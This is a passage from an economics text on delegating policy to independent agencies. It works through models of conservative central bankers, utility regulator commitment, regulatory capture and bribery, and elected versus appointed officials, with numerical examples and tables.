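Output averages zero whatever the value of m. The central banker's attempts to raise it produce average inflation of mk and nothing else, because everyone has seen them coming. A larger m does have one benefit, which is that it makes output less sensitive to shocks. Using society's own weight λ to judge the results, the expected loss is:

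Expected loss = λk² + m²k² + σ²(λ + m²) / (1 + m)²

Differentiating with respect to m and setting the result to zero gives the condition for the best appointee:

m·k² = σ²(λ − m) / (1 + m)³

When m is zero, the left side is zero and the right side is positive, and when m equals λ, the reverse is true. The best m therefore lies between zero and λ, so the ideal appointee is tougher on inflation than society but still cares about output.

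With λ = 1, k = 1 and σ² = 4, the loss divides up as follows.

| Who sets inflation | Cost of average inflation | Cost of swings in inflation | Cost of swings in output | Cost of missing k | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government (m = 1) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| Appointee who ignores output (m = 0) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Best appointee (m ≈ 0.53) | 0.28 | 0.48 | 1.71 | 1.00 | 3.47 |
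| Government bound to an ideal rule | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |

Appointing someone who ignores output is worse than not delegating. In a bad year with a shock of −2, this person keeps inflation at zero and lets output fall by 2, whereas the government would let inflation rise to 2 and output fall by only 1. The best appointee allows inflation of about 1.2 and a fall in output of about 1.3. Delegating to that person closes just over half the gap between the government's own result and the ideal rule.

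Partial independence is better than either extreme because a small move away from either one does little harm and brings a clear benefit. A government that sets inflation itself already responds to shocks in the way that suits society, so a slightly tougher appointee does little harm to that response and clearly reduces average inflation. If the appointee instead ignores output, a little flexibility adds hardly any average inflation and makes bad years noticeably milder. The best weight for the appointee to place on output, m, would be zero if there were no shocks, and it moves closer to society's own weight, λ, as shocks get larger.

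Strictly speaking, m describes the appointee's priorities, not the legal protection of the post. Levine, Stern and Trillas (2003), in *Independent Utility Regulators*, connect the two by assuming that central bankers are naturally very conservative. A fully insulated banker then acts on a weight close to zero, and political influence moves that weight back towards the government's own. Under this assumption, the formula gives a best degree of independence, although it depends on the banker's own priorities. Debelle and Fischer, in *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?*, conclude that a bank can be too independent, which admirers of central banks tended to miss.

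Debelle and Fischer also tested a prediction of Rogoff's model. If countries suffer similar shocks and differ only in how conservative their central banks are, those with steadier inflation should have less steady output. Across industrial countries from 1960 to 1992, those with steadier inflation instead tended to have steadier output growth too, though the relationship is not statistically significant without Greece. Debelle and Fischer suspect that some countries had larger shocks and less capable policymakers, which would hide the trade-off, so the data neither refute the model nor do much to confirm it.

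### An override that costs something

Susanne Lohmann's *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992) improves on Rogoff's arrangement by letting the government overrule or dismiss the central banker, though doing so adds to the government's loss. The numbers above can illustrate this if we simplify her model by holding expected inflation at 0.53. If an override adds one unit of loss, the government leaves the central banker alone after a shock of −2, because taking over would reduce society's loss by only about 0.6. After a shock of −6, taking over would reduce it by about 2.7, so the government would override.

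The central banker knows this too. Without the threat of an override, the banker would respond to a shock of −6 by setting inflation at about 2.6. With the threat, the banker raises inflation to about 3.1, just enough to make an override not worthwhile. The government never has to use its power, and in ordinary years the banker can ignore the threat.

Lohmann found that the override works best when it is somewhat difficult to use, but not prohibitively so. If the government could use it without any difficulty, it would in effect set inflation itself every year, and the expected loss would return to 4.0. A prohibitively difficult override would leave the government with Rogoff's appointee, who responds too weakly in a crisis. In practice, a minister might be allowed to override only in public, with stated reasons and perhaps a vote in parliament.

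### A different person or a different duty?

It is difficult to find somebody with exactly the right priorities, and the public also has to recognise that the person has them. Rogoff thought that people could learn something from a candidate's career, friends and past statements. A government can instead appoint an ordinary competent official and make toughness a requirement of the job. Levine and colleagues call this "as if" delegation, and they prefer it because the government can then choose people for their ability without predicting their future attitudes.

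Lars Svensson showed in *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* that giving a central banker a duty can work better than appointing a conservative one. In the worked example, the central banker puts the same weight on output as society does but is given an inflation target of −1, although society wants zero. The temptation to raise output pushes average inflation one point above the target, to zero, and the banker still responds to shocks as society would wish. The expected loss is 3.0, the same as under the ideal rule.

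A target set in advance works less well when the temptation to inflate changes from year to year. In *Rogoff's "conservative" central banker restored*, Herrendorf and Lockwood consider workers who learn something about a shock before they agree their wages. The inflation bias then varies with what the workers learn, and the target cannot adjust to it, so a conservative appointee becomes useful again. A government could also quietly revise an odd-looking target.

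### From inflation to water bills

Levine and colleagues apply Rogoff's argument about central banks to utility regulators. In their model, a firm can invest now to reduce its costs later, and a regulator then sets the price to maximise consumers' gains plus α times the firm's profit. A government that values a pound to consumers and a pound to the firm equally has α = 1. The equivalent of Rogoff's conservative central banker is a regulator with α above 1, who gives the firm's profit more weight than the government does.

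Their illustrative figures imply a price of about 1.67 if the regulator keeps its promise. A regulator that broke the promise after the firm had invested could lower the price to about 1.37. But if the firm expects this, it does not invest, its costs stay high, and the price is about 2.18, so consumers pay more than they would if the regulator were bound to keep its promise.

In Rogoff's model of monetary policy, even a slightly conservative central banker helps, but in the utility model a slight lean towards the firm achieves nothing, because investors either recover their money or they don't. With the same figures, the firm invests only when the regulator values a pound of profit at least about 1.8 times as much as a pound for consumers. Well above that level, the price rises so far that delegation does more harm than good. A utility regulator that is only partly insulated could therefore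 fail to attract any investment, although in practice investors differ in how much risk they accept, which would make the threshold less sharp.

A pro-firm regulator is better for customers than it sounds. Britain's Utilities Act 2000 states the same duty more neatly by requiring the energy regulator to protect both existing and future consumers. Future consumers need somebody to build power stations and pipes, so the regulator cannot take everything from investors to please current customers.

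Other differences make it harder for regulators than for central banks to establish credibility. Anyone can check a central bank against the inflation rate, but price changes alone don't show whether a utility regulator is doing well, since a good one might lower prices in one country and raise them in another where they were too low to pay for maintenance. Central banks also have a constituency because many voters know the damage that very high inflation can do, while few people feel strongly about the return on capital in the water industry. Levine and colleagues also note that a telecoms regulator deals directly with competing companies, and that general competition law might eventually replace it.

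*The Same, But Different* (Gilardi, 2007) explains that former state monopolies in Europe remained powerful after privatisation, and that new competitors might stay out if they expected ministers to favour the old company. These competitors needed a believable promise about fair treatment as well as prices, and an independent regulator was one way to make it.

Giandomenico Majone, a political scientist who wrote about the rise of a "regulatory state" in Europe, treated this kind of delegation as a pledge. Politicians normally prefer officials who share their aims and whom they can correct afterwards. But a government that wants investors to believe its promises needs an official who may disagree with it and whom it cannot easily correct. Majone compared such a regulator to a trustee, who manages property for someone else's benefit and does not take orders from the person who handed it over.

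A government can also make such a pledge without delegating. In *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment*, Levy and Spiller (1994) compared telecommunications regulation in Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and the United Kingdom, and found that very different procedures could produce satisfactory results as long as something restrained arbitrary action by the administration. In some countries, a detailed law or a licence enforced by the courts may restrain the administration better than an agency with wide discretion. Chile's telecoms regulator was not independent but worked within tight legal rules, while Britain's Oftel had much more freedom.

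Levine and colleagues accept that simple rules or contracts may work best in poor countries with weak institutions, but they warn that these can cause problems when circumstances change. They cite conflicts that followed privatisation in Chile and other Latin American countries, and studies that partly blame rigid arrangements for California's electricity crisis. They prefer to give the regulator limited discretion and require it to use that discretion openly. The choice depends on whether a country faces more risk from ministers interfering or from events the contract doesn't cover.

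### What stops the government from breaking the agency?

All of this assumes that a government which cannot commit itself to a price can commit itself to a regulator, which seems inconsistent. A minister who would break a promise to investors to win votes could also dismiss the regulator, change the law or threaten to do either. Rogoff reports the view that an independent central bank is "a mere veil", which the government will tear away as soon as the two seriously disagree. Levine and colleagues regard this as the fundamental theoretical problem with Rogoff's solution.

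Rogoff replied that delegation can help even if the government can revoke it, provided that revoking it takes time. An inflation surprise works only until people renegotiate their wages. If wage contracts last a year and changing the central bank's charter takes two years of hearings and debates, people will have renegotiated before the government can act. He admitted that the delay also needs explaining, because if everyone in the legislature wanted to reverse the bank's decision, nobody would use the procedures to stall. There must therefore be some people, such as creditors, who would lose from the change and have allies in the legislature.

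Delay protects a water plant less well, because the plant will still be there in two years. To see how much difference delay makes, suppose the minister in the opening example cuts the price immediately, saving customers £30 million in each of the plant's ten years. Investors never trust the government again, so when the plant wears out nobody replaces it, and customers lose £20 million a year from then on.

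If the government values next year's money at roughly 5% less than this year's, the immediate gain from breaking its promise is worth £232 million and the later loss £246 million, so it keeps the promise even without an agency. At 6%, the gain is £221 million and the loss only £186 million, so it breaks the promise. A regulator that takes two years to remove reduces the gain at 6% to £166 million, and the government keeps its promise again. But the regulator raises the discount rate at which the government breaks its promise only from about 5.2% to 6.6%. A minister who thinks mainly about the next election discounts the future far more steeply than that, and delay will help only if it pushes the lower bills past polling day.

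A government's promise to investors in a utility therefore depends mainly on interference being easy to see and damaging to the government. A price cut can look like a technical adjustment to new information, whereas sacking a regulator or rewriting its statute is hard to present as anything other than interference, and investors in other industries will notice. Interference may also damage a government's relations abroad. Christensen and colleagues describe how the European Commission, in assessing countries that hoped to join the European Union in 2004, repeatedly examined whether their regulators were independent in fact and had enough resources. A government that dismissed its energy regulator would have put its bid for membership at risk, as well as investment in its next power station.

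But undermining an agency's independence is not always slow, visible and politically damaging. A minister needs no new law if the chair will resign when asked, as reportedly happened at Britain's Competition and Markets Authority. How much credibility the government loses then depends on whether investors see the departure as a change of strategy or as a warning about every later promise.

Scholars disagree about which political systems make the pledge believable. An agency is harder to abolish when several parties, chambers or levels of government, known as veto players, must all agree to change the law. Research on central banks therefore tends to treat veto players as a condition for meaningful independence. According to Gilardi, Lohmann's later work on Germany found that the central bank was more sensitive to political pressure when the veto players had more similar preferences, because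 they could then have agreed more easily to curb it. Levy and Spiller's work suggests, however, that a country with many veto players may not need an independent regulator, because veto players also make the policy itself harder to change.

Gilardi found support for both views in Western Europe, but for different institutions. Central banks had more formal independence in countries with many veto players, while regulators had more in countries with few. Governments that can easily change the law may create independent regulators because investors have the most reason to doubt their promises, but these governments can also take that independence away most easily.

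Spiller and Vogelsang (1994), in *Regulation, institutions, and commitment in the British telecommunications sector*, report that investment in the industry rose sharply even though the constitution did not protect investors if the government or the regulator changed its mind. They attribute this to the British courts' tradition of upholding contracts, supported by several safeguards that were weak separately but reinforced one another. An agency may not need complete protection from ministers if a minister who overrode it would still have to deal with the licences and the courts.

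This does not explain why a minister who wants votes would set up such an arrangement. Christensen and colleagues object that only a benevolent politician would see time inconsistency as a problem worth solving, and that opportunistic ones will not necessarily limit their own power. Privatisation is part of the answer, because the government is then the seller. Buyers pay more for shares in a telephone company if they expect fair prices after the sale, and the government receives the money at once. The government accordingly created Oftel as part of the sale of British Telecom to private shareholders in 1984. After the sale that incentive is gone, and the government has reason to leave the regulator alone only as long as it wants investors to pay for the next network.

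## What if the regulator knows more than the government, or is close to the industry?

In the arguments about elections and investors, a minister could set the price of water as competently as a regulator, and the problem was what the minister would want to do later. But governments also hand decisions to regulators because regulators know things that ministers don't, such as how often power stations fail or what it costs to run a gas network. A regulator can hide this information from the government, sometimes in return for rewards from the industry.

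### Ignorance or disagreement

An electricity system needs a margin of spare generating capacity in case power stations break down. Too little causes blackouts, and too much raises bills. Suppose the government knows that the right margin averages 15% of peak demand, but the right margin in a given year depends on the condition of the power stations, which only the regulator knows. The government's loss is the square of the gap, in percentage points, between the actual margin and the one it would choose if it also knew their condition.

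If the government decides for itself, its best choice is 15%, and its expected loss is the variance of the right figure, σ². If it leaves the decision to the regulator, it no longer suffers from ignorance, but it may suffer from disagreement. A regulator who would take the blame for a blackout might want a margin b points larger than the government would like, and will choose it every year. The government's loss is then b², so it should delegate when:

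b² < σ²

If σ² is 4, the government's guess is typically wrong by about two points. Delegating to a regulator with b = 1 reduces the government's loss from 4 to 1, so the government delegates. Delegating to a regulator with b = 3 would raise the loss to 9, so the government does better with its own guess.

David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran used this kind of model to explain American lawmaking in *Delegating Powers* (1999). They compared Congress to a company that can make a part or buy it. Congress can write a detailed law with the help of its own committees, or pass a vaguer one and let an agency fill in the details. They found that Congress delegated less when the president came from the other party, as the model predicts, because b is then larger. Delegation was still common. Of the 257 important American laws they counted from 1947 to 1990, 81% gave authority to at least one cabinet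 department and 38% to independent regulatory agencies (cited in Faure-Grimaud and Martimort, *Political Stabilization by an Independent Regulator*, 2007).

Besides keeping the decision or giving it away, the government can delegate it within limits. The textbook chapter *Delegation* (2013) discusses such limits as a remedy for "bureaucratic drift", the gap between what the legislature wants and what the agency does. In the electricity example, the limit could be a maximum margin. The government could also ask the regulator for advice and then decide for itself. The table compares these options, assuming the right margin is equally likely to lie anywhere within about 3.5 points of 15%, which keeps the variance at 4.

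| Who decides | Expected loss if b = 1 | Expected loss if b = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Government, without advice | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Government, after the regulator's advice | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| Regulator, with no limit | 1.00 | 9.00 |
| Regulator, below the best maximum | 0.81 | 3.80 |

With b = 3, the best maximum is about 15.5%. The regulator chooses the maximum in most years and goes lower only in the few years when the system needs much less capacity than usual. For the government, setting this maximum is only slightly better than deciding alone. With b = 1, the best maximum is about 17.5%, and the regulator can use its knowledge in most years.

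The result for advice matters most for independence. *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, explains why advisers give vague advice when their aims differ from those of the person they advise. If the regulator recommends 18% when the right figure is 17%, the minister learns to subtract a point. The regulator then starts recommending 19%, and soon the minister cannot rely on exact figures. With b = 1, the minister can believe the regulator only about whether the right margin is above or below 13%, and with b = 3, not even about that.

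A minister who can freely overrule the regulator is in the same position as one who only takes its advice. With b = 1, keeping that power doubles the government's expected loss, because the regulator no longer has a reason to reveal what it knows through its decisions. A cap fixed in advance does less damage, because the regulator can still use its knowledge freely below the cap.

### Why would an official bother to learn?

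Officials have to learn on the job about things like the condition of each power station. This takes effort, and much of what they learn is worth little to other employers. Gailmard and Patty (2007), in *Slackers and Zealots*, argue that this exposes officials to a hold-up problem, much like that of the water company that has built its treatment plant. Once officials have made the effort, the government can end their jobs or use their knowledge for policies they dislike, so officials who expect this won't make the effort.

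In their model, "zealots" care about policy and "slackers" care only about pay. The legislature cannot tell them apart or pay a bonus for expertise. After the first of two periods, officials can earn more outside government. Slackers therefore learn nothing and leave as soon as they can. Zealots may learn and stay, but only if they expect enough discretion to shape policy and a good chance of keeping their jobs.

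A simplified example shows why they need both. Suppose that acquiring expertise costs a zealot 1.5, each period of informed discretion is worth 1, and staying for the second period means giving up 0.2 in pay. If the job is secure, the zealot can expect a benefit of 1.8 from acquiring expertise and will do so. If there is only an even chance of keeping the job, the expected benefit falls to 1.4 and the zealot will not. Even a zealot with a secure job will not acquire expertise if the legislature will take the discretion away in the second period. In the electricity example, a government that kept the power to dismiss or overrule its officials at will could end up with officials who never became experts.

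However, the officials who become experts are the zealots, who have policy views of their own. The legislature would prefer expert slackers, who would carry out its wishes without adding their own, but slackers in the model have no incentive to become experts. Gailmard and Patty conclude that the old ideal of "neutral competence", a civil service of experts with no agenda, conflicts with officials' incentives unless the zealots happen to agree with the legislature. A government that wants expert officials therefore usually has to accept some disagreement with them.

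They developed this argument for American civil servants with near-permanent jobs, so it applies more loosely to a chair with a five-year term. It is also weaker for general skills, such as economics or machine learning, which other employers will pay for. They explain in theory how an expert civil service could arise, but do not measure how much officials learn when their jobs become more secure.

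### When the firm pays for silence

A firm's influence may also make a regulator's aims differ from the government's. George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) argued that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole's *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991) models how a government that expected this would respond. The model has three levels: a government, a regulator who may learn the firm's costs, and a firm that would rather the government did not learn them. Korkmaz's *Explorations on the Accountability of Independent Regulatory Agencies* (2009) works through a simpler version, which invented numbers can illustrate.

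A gas company's costs are equally likely to be £20 or £30 a unit, and the government must cover them. Customers value the first unit at about £100 and each further unit at £1 less. If the government knew the company's costs, it would order 80 units at the low cost and 70 at the high cost. But it doesn't know, so a low-cost company could claim to be a high-cost one and collect £10 too much on each of 70 units, or £700 in all.

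Without a regulator, the government can only make lying less profitable. It orders 60 units from a company that reports high costs, which reduces the gain from lying to £600, and it lets a low-cost company keep £600 if it reports its costs truthfully.

A regulator can improve on this. Suppose that when a company's costs are low, the regulator finds proof 80% of the time, and can hide the proof but cannot forge it. The company would pay almost its whole gain to keep the proof hidden. But it can seldom pay openly in cash, and a later job or a discreet favour may be worth less to the regulator than it costs the company. If the regulator gets only half the value, the government can prevent the deal by paying the regulator that half for each proof. The government can also order less from high-cost companies, which reduces both the bribe and the reward needed to match it.

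| Who finds out the costs | Units ordered at the high cost | Company's gain from hiding low costs | Reward for proof | Public's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government, always | 70 | none | none | £2,825 |
| Honest regulator | 68 | £680 | none | £2,756 |
| Corruptible regulator | 64 | £640 | £320 | £2,624 |
| Nobody | 60 | £600 | none | £2,500 |

The general rule, for a government that puts no weight on the company's profit, is to order gas until one more unit is worth:

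high cost + Δ × v / (1 − v) × [(1 − x) + xk]

Here Δ is the difference between the two costs, v is the chance that costs are low, x is the chance that the regulator then finds proof, and k is the share of a bribe's value that reaches the regulator. In the example this comes to 30 + 10 × (0.2 + 0.4) = £36, which gives 64 units.

The government prevents all bribes in this model, but the rewards and smaller orders it uses to do so reduce the public's gain. The threat of capture can therefore do harm even when there are no scandals. The corruptible regulator still adds £124 to the public's expected gain, about half of what an honest one would add. It would add nothing only if it got the full benefit of any bribe (k = 1).

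Governments seldom pay regulators for each discovery. It is more practical to reduce how much a firm can gain from the regulator's decision. For example, a government could set a common price formula for all gas companies instead of letting the regulator judge each company's costs. Companies would then gain less from influencing the regulator, but the government would also make less use of the regulator's knowledge.

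### Can a regulator open to capture still steady policy?

Faure-Grimaud and Martimort argue that a regulator who stays in office when the government changes is a more useful partner for a company than one who loses the job whenever a new party takes power. The company can make a deal with the replaceable regulator only after an election. With the independent regulator, it can also make a deal before the election that covers either result. The government therefore has more possible deals to prevent, and preventing them costs more.

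The same arrangement also makes policy steadier. Faure-Grimaud and Martimort assume that large bribes are disproportionately hard to conceal, so an independent regulator prefers two moderate bribes, one under each party, to a large one and a small one. The cost of keeping this regulator honest then depends on an average of what the company would gain under each party's policy, so each party has to take its rival's policy into account when setting its own. In *Regulatory Inertia*, Faure-Grimaud and Martimort (2003) had already found that independence makes it harder for each majority to move policy towards its ideal, and that the current majority can use this to influence what a future majority does.

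Suppose the best policy for society is 5 on some scale, while one party prefers 2 and the other 8. If society's loss is the square of the distance from 5, it loses 9 in every term as the parties alternate. An independent regulator who held the parties to 3 and 7 would reduce the loss to 4, so independence is worthwhile if the extra cost of preventing capture is less than 5. In the 2007 model, the gain from stability outweighs that cost, so independence raises expected welfare, judged before anyone knows who will win. A party that has just won may still prefer a regulator it can replace.

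The result depends on the 2007 model's assumption about concealment. In examples like mine, stability helps only if the two parties' positions lie on opposite sides of what society needs. If both parties favoured the company, a steadier policy would only favour it more consistently.

### How closely should the government watch?

A government can also investigate the regulator. Korkmaz assumes that a pro-consumer government investigates whenever the regulator reports high costs, while a pro-business one never does. Suppose a bribe is worth £320 to the regulator and an investigation uncovers it 40% of the time. Under a pro-consumer government, a fine of more than £480 then deters a regulator who is replaced when the governing party changes. Under a pro-business government, no fine is enough, because the regulator is never investigated.

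An independent regulator may make a deal before the election, without knowing which party will win. If the parties are equally likely to win and the deal cannot be undone afterwards, the probability of discovery is 20%, and only a fine of more than £1,280 deters the regulator. With a fine of £1,000, the independent regulator takes the bribe whoever wins, whereas a governing party's own regulator takes it only if that party is pro-business. With a fine of £1,500, the independent regulator refuses the bribe, but the pro-business party's regulator still accepts it. Whether independence reduces corruption can therefore depend on both the size of the fine and which party is in power.

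Korkmaz also finds that a government should investigate more often when the regulator keeps more of any bribe, or when investigations are less likely to uncover one. She treats investigations as free, which makes frequent checking look better than it would be in practice. A partisan government may also use investigations to push the regulator's decisions towards the group it favours. One of her remedies is to reward a regulator who takes a bribe and then confesses. A large enough reward stops the company from offering the bribe, so the government never has to pay the reward.

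Voters can do some of the supervising if they elect the regulator, as some American states do. *Accountability in Government and Regulatory Policies* (Guerriero, 2008) models when a state would choose election over appointment. It predicts election where information about firms' costs is harder to gather, where society is less concerned about investment, and where regulators are more tempted by future jobs in the industry. This makes sense if elected officials favour customers, which helps when companies can easily hide their costs but is harmful when the state needs those companies to build power stations.

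The model also predicts that states are more likely to elect regulators where political competition is closer, and Guerriero reports that data from the American electricity market fit all these predictions. Hanssen found the reverse for judges, whom states with closer competition were less likely to choose in partisan elections. The two results may be compatible, because electing a regulator takes the appointment away from a governor who might belong to the other party.

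Guerriero found that electricity was cheaper in states that elected their regulators or the judges of their highest courts, and that prices there responded less to changes in the companies' costs. This could mean that elected officials resist the industry better, or that they hold prices down even though this reduces future investment, as the minister in the water example would. Low prices alone don't show which explanation is right.

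### Does less political control mean more industry influence?

The argument that a regulator free of politicians will fall under the influence of the industry is common, but it depends on the assumption that politicians are willing and able to resist that influence themselves. *Lobbies, Delegation and the Under-investment Problem in Regulation* (Evans, Levine and Trillas, 2006) drops that assumption and compares a system in which firms lobby elected politicians with one in which the government delegates to a regulator who leans for or against the industry. Firms can offer politicians campaign money or jobs in their constituencies, which are of less use to a regulator who never stands for election.

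Some invented probabilities illustrate the trade-off. Suppose a company has a 30% chance of winning over the regulator on a given decision. If the regulator is fully insulated, the company has a 30% chance of getting its way. If a minister can overrule the regulator, the company can try to win over the minister instead. If it fails, the minister will notice and reverse half of the decisions that the regulator makes in the company's favour.

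If the company has a 10% chance of winning over the minister, its overall chance of success under political control is about 24%, compared with 30% under an insulated regulator, so insulation increases its influence. If its chance with the minister is also 30%, its overall chance under political control rises to about 41%, and insulation reduces its influence. The break-even point is a chance of about 18% with the minister. This is well below the company's chance with the regulator because a vigilant minister catches only some of the regulator's favours. A minister who knows little about the industry will catch fewer, which strengthens the case for insulation.

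The European Commission's handling of a 1991 aircraft merger shows how industry influence can come through politicians. ATR, a Franco-Italian aircraft maker, wanted to buy its rival De Havilland. The Commission's Merger Task Force recommended blocking the deal because the combined company would dominate its market. Faure-Grimaud and Martimort recount that the French and Italian governments strongly criticised the recommendation but had little means of controlling the officials. Leon Brittan, the responsible commissioner, replied that nobody wanted a system that served only "the countries that shout loudest". More political control would probably have helped the companies. But Faure-Grimaud and Martimort also mention critics who found European merger control opaque and lax, which may be signs of capture. An agency that resists governments in one case may still be too close to industry in others.

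If companies can influence both the minister and the regulator, the government can give up the power to decide cases but keep the power to investigate how the regulator decides them. Companies then gain less by lobbying the minister, and a regulator who favours them still risks being caught. But a pro-business government may not use its power to investigate. Giving that power to a court or a public audit office would make the checks depend less on who is in government, as long as the investigators know the industry well enough to recognise favourable treatment.

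## When do voters gain from a regulator they cannot vote out?

A government may insulate a regulator for reasons that do not benefit voters, such as protecting a favour it has sold to an industry. Whether voters should want insulation depends on what elections do for them. Elections let voters remove officials who do not share their aims, and the fear of removal gives such officials a reason to behave better while in office. But elections can also make a well-meaning official choose what is popular over what she knows to be right.

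### How elections lead officials to pander

*The Politician and the Judge* (Maskin and Tirole, 2004) combines these effects in a single model, which an invented example can illustrate. A newspaper has alarmed people about a food additive, and an official must decide whether to ban it. Voters think there is a 60% chance that a ban is right, while the official knows whether it is. There is a 70% chance that she wants what voters would want if they knew what she knows. Otherwise she wants the opposite, perhaps because she has friends in the industry. A second, unrelated decision comes later, and there may be an election between the two. Assume for now that voters will not find out before the election whether the first decision was right.

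If voters cannot remove the official, she follows her own judgement both times, so voters can expect 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4 right decisions out of two. If they settled both questions by referendum, they could expect 1.2.

An elected official who values her job more than the first decision will ban the additive regardless of what she knows. Voters think a ban is probably right, so they would take a refusal as a sign that she does not share their aims. Choosing what voters currently favour while knowing it is wrong is called pandering. Every such official bans the additive, so voters learn nothing about her from the ban. They can expect 0.6 right decisions from the first choice and 0.7 from the second, when she no longer faces an election. The total of 1.3 is halfway between the totals for a referendum and for an official they cannot remove, so pandering never beats the better of those two.

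An elected official who cares more about the decision than about her job follows her own judgement. A ban then raises voters' confidence that she shares their aims from 70% to 78%, while a refusal to ban lowers it to 61%, so they re-elect her only after a ban. A good official who rightly refuses loses her job, but on average voters get a better official for the second decision.

| Who decides | Right decisions out of two, if voters' favourite is right 60% of the time | The same, if it is right 80% of the time |
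|---|---|---|
| Voters, by referendum | 1.20 | 1.60 |
| Official whom voters cannot remove | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| Elected official who panders | 1.30 | 1.50 |
| Elected official who follows her own judgement | 1.44 | 1.53 |
| Elected official who expects voters to learn the truth in time | 1.70 | 1.70 |

In the right-hand column, where voters are well informed, even an official who panders to them serves them better than one they cannot remove. The case for insulation is strongest when voters know little about the question and officials badly want to keep their jobs.

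The bottom row shows why the speed of feedback also matters. An official who wants to keep her job, and expects voters to discover whether she was right, has a reason to make the right decision even if she would prefer the wrong one. Suppose keeping the job is worth twice as much to her as getting her way on the first decision. If the chance that voters learn the truth in time is above 25%, Maskin and Tirole's conditions rule out full pandering. Above 50%, she always makes the right first decision. Between 25% and 50%, officials who share voters' aims always choose correctly, and the others sometimes do.

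An electricity regulator who allows too little spare capacity may cause blackouts within a few winters, whereas the harm from a food additive could take decades to appear. Voters therefore have more reason to insulate the regulator of additives. But a government can also speed up the feedback by using a monitor. Maskin and Tirole mention the US General Accounting Office, which evaluated the work of other parts of government. They tentatively suggest insulating such a monitor, because an elected one might pander too. Voters could then give up their power over only the monitor and still vote out the official who makes the decisions.

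### Learning the answer, and how much to leave open

So far the official has known the right answer without effort. Now suppose she has to pay to find out, and that a right decision is worth 10 to her. What she learns will change her decision only in the 40% of cases where a ban is wrong, so an official with a secure job will spend up to 4. An elected official who rejects the ban in those cases loses her job. If the job is worth 6 to her, her net gain from getting the decision right is only 4, so she will spend only up to 1.6. She may be more willing to pay for opinion polls, which show what voters already believe. Maskin and Tirole therefore conclude that highly technical decisions may be best left to judges or appointed officials.

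They also argue that these officials should have less discretion than elected ones. Suppose an existing limit on the additive is safe but imperfect, worth 0.65 of a right decision. An official with a 70% chance of being right should be free to replace it, but if the limit were worth 0.75, voters would do better to keep it. The threshold is 0.70 for an official they cannot remove. It is 0.72 for an elected official who follows her own judgement, because her choice also helps voters decide whether to keep her. That difference is too small on its own to justify giving unelected officials much narrower powers, though it is in the same direction as most constitutions, which give them less discretion.

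Maskin and Tirole would leave the most important decisions to politicians. They argue that an official who expects to be remembered for a decision, such as whether to go to war, is less tempted to pander. This holds only if officials get credit for the decisions that matter most to the public. A regulator who prevents an accident may get no credit, because nobody knows that it would have happened.

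Insulation can also protect minorities. Consider a waste incinerator that saves most of a city's residents a little money but may harm the few who live beside it. Building it makes the city as a whole better off by 1 in 70% of cases and worse off by 4 in the other 30%. The majority always votes to build, so the average result is −0.5. Suppose instead that an official decides, and that she has a 40% chance of weighing both groups fairly, a 40% chance of siding with the majority and a 20% chance of siding with the neighbours. If voters cannot remove her, the average result is 0.08. If they can remove her and she does not pander, the average is about 0.05, because voters tend to re-elect officials who side with the majority.

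Elected officials can face severe pressure in such cases. Gilbert recounts that Iowa's Supreme Court unanimously held in 2009 that same-sex couples had a right to marry. A year later voters removed three of the justices, after out-of-state groups spent nearly a million dollars on advertisements against them.

Evidence from the American states suggests that elections change how officials decide. Timothy Besley and Abigail Payne found that people file more employment-discrimination claims in states where judges face re-election. They attribute this to the judges' incentives rather than to differences in who becomes a judge. In Besley and Stephen Coate's model of utility regulation, elected regulators are friendlier to consumers than appointed ones. One reason is that people choose a governor mainly for positions on taxes, schools and crime, so the governor can appoint a pro-industry regulator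 without losing many votes. When voters elect the regulator separately, electricity prices become the main issue.

Besley and Coate, and later Guerriero, found lower electricity prices in states that elect their regulators. Lower prices may again mean less investment, since households see the price on every bill but seldom know the condition of the power lines.

### Which tasks suit an appointed official?

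Elections may make officials work harder but cannot increase their ability. Alesina and Tabellini's *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (2007) finds that career officials are preferable for technical tasks in which ability matters more than effort, or when it is very uncertain whether the policymaker has the necessary ability.

Tasks that redistribute money are harder to assign. Alesina and Tabellini's 2003 draft gave such tasks to politicians when the tasks set large groups of voters against one another. By 2007 they considered the answer ambiguous, because it depends on what instructions the official can be given. For example, a water regulator who must keep poor households' bills below 3% of their income has less freedom to choose who benefits than one told only to be fair. The 2004 version, later developed into articles published in 2007 and 2008, also favours politicians when the public's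 wishes may change or when a policy's losers need compensation. A regulator who raises water prices, for instance, usually cannot cut taxes for the families who suffer most.

Politicians do not necessarily delegate the tasks that would be best for voters. In the 2007 article, they prefer to keep redistributive policies whether or not delegation would make voters better off. Their reasons for keeping or delegating a task can also have little to do with the public's welfare. In related work, Alesina and Tabellini observe that trade policy, which attracts campaign contributions, remains highly political, while governments hand monetary policy, which is risky, to central banks they can blame when things go wrong.

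Eggertsson and Le Borgne (2005), in *Dynamic Incentives and the Optimal Delegation of Political Power*, reach a similar conclusion even though everyone in their model has the same aims. Politicians differ from career officials only in that they face an election. An official's chance of being right depends on ability, effort and, in a second term, what she learned in the first.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an official with no special ability who makes no effort is right half the time. Half of the candidates have an ability that adds 20 percentage points, but nobody knows which half. Effort in the first term adds 10 points. In the second term, the experience gained adds 10 points and fresh effort adds 5. Public opinion reflects people's average ability but no effort, so it is right 60% of the time.

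| | First term | Second term |
|---|---|---|
| Following public opinion | 60% | 60% |
| Long-term appointee, average | 70% | 75% |
| Long-term appointee without special ability | 60% | 65% |
| Newcomer in the second term, average | – | 65% |

A politician may follow public opinion even when her own information is better. If she goes along with a popular war that turns out badly, everybody made the same mistake, so voters learn nothing about her judgement. If she opposes the war and it turns out well, she looks incompetent. The result for voters is similar to that with Maskin and Tirole's official, although she has no unpopular aims to hide. A politician who will follow opinion anyway also has little reason to study the question.

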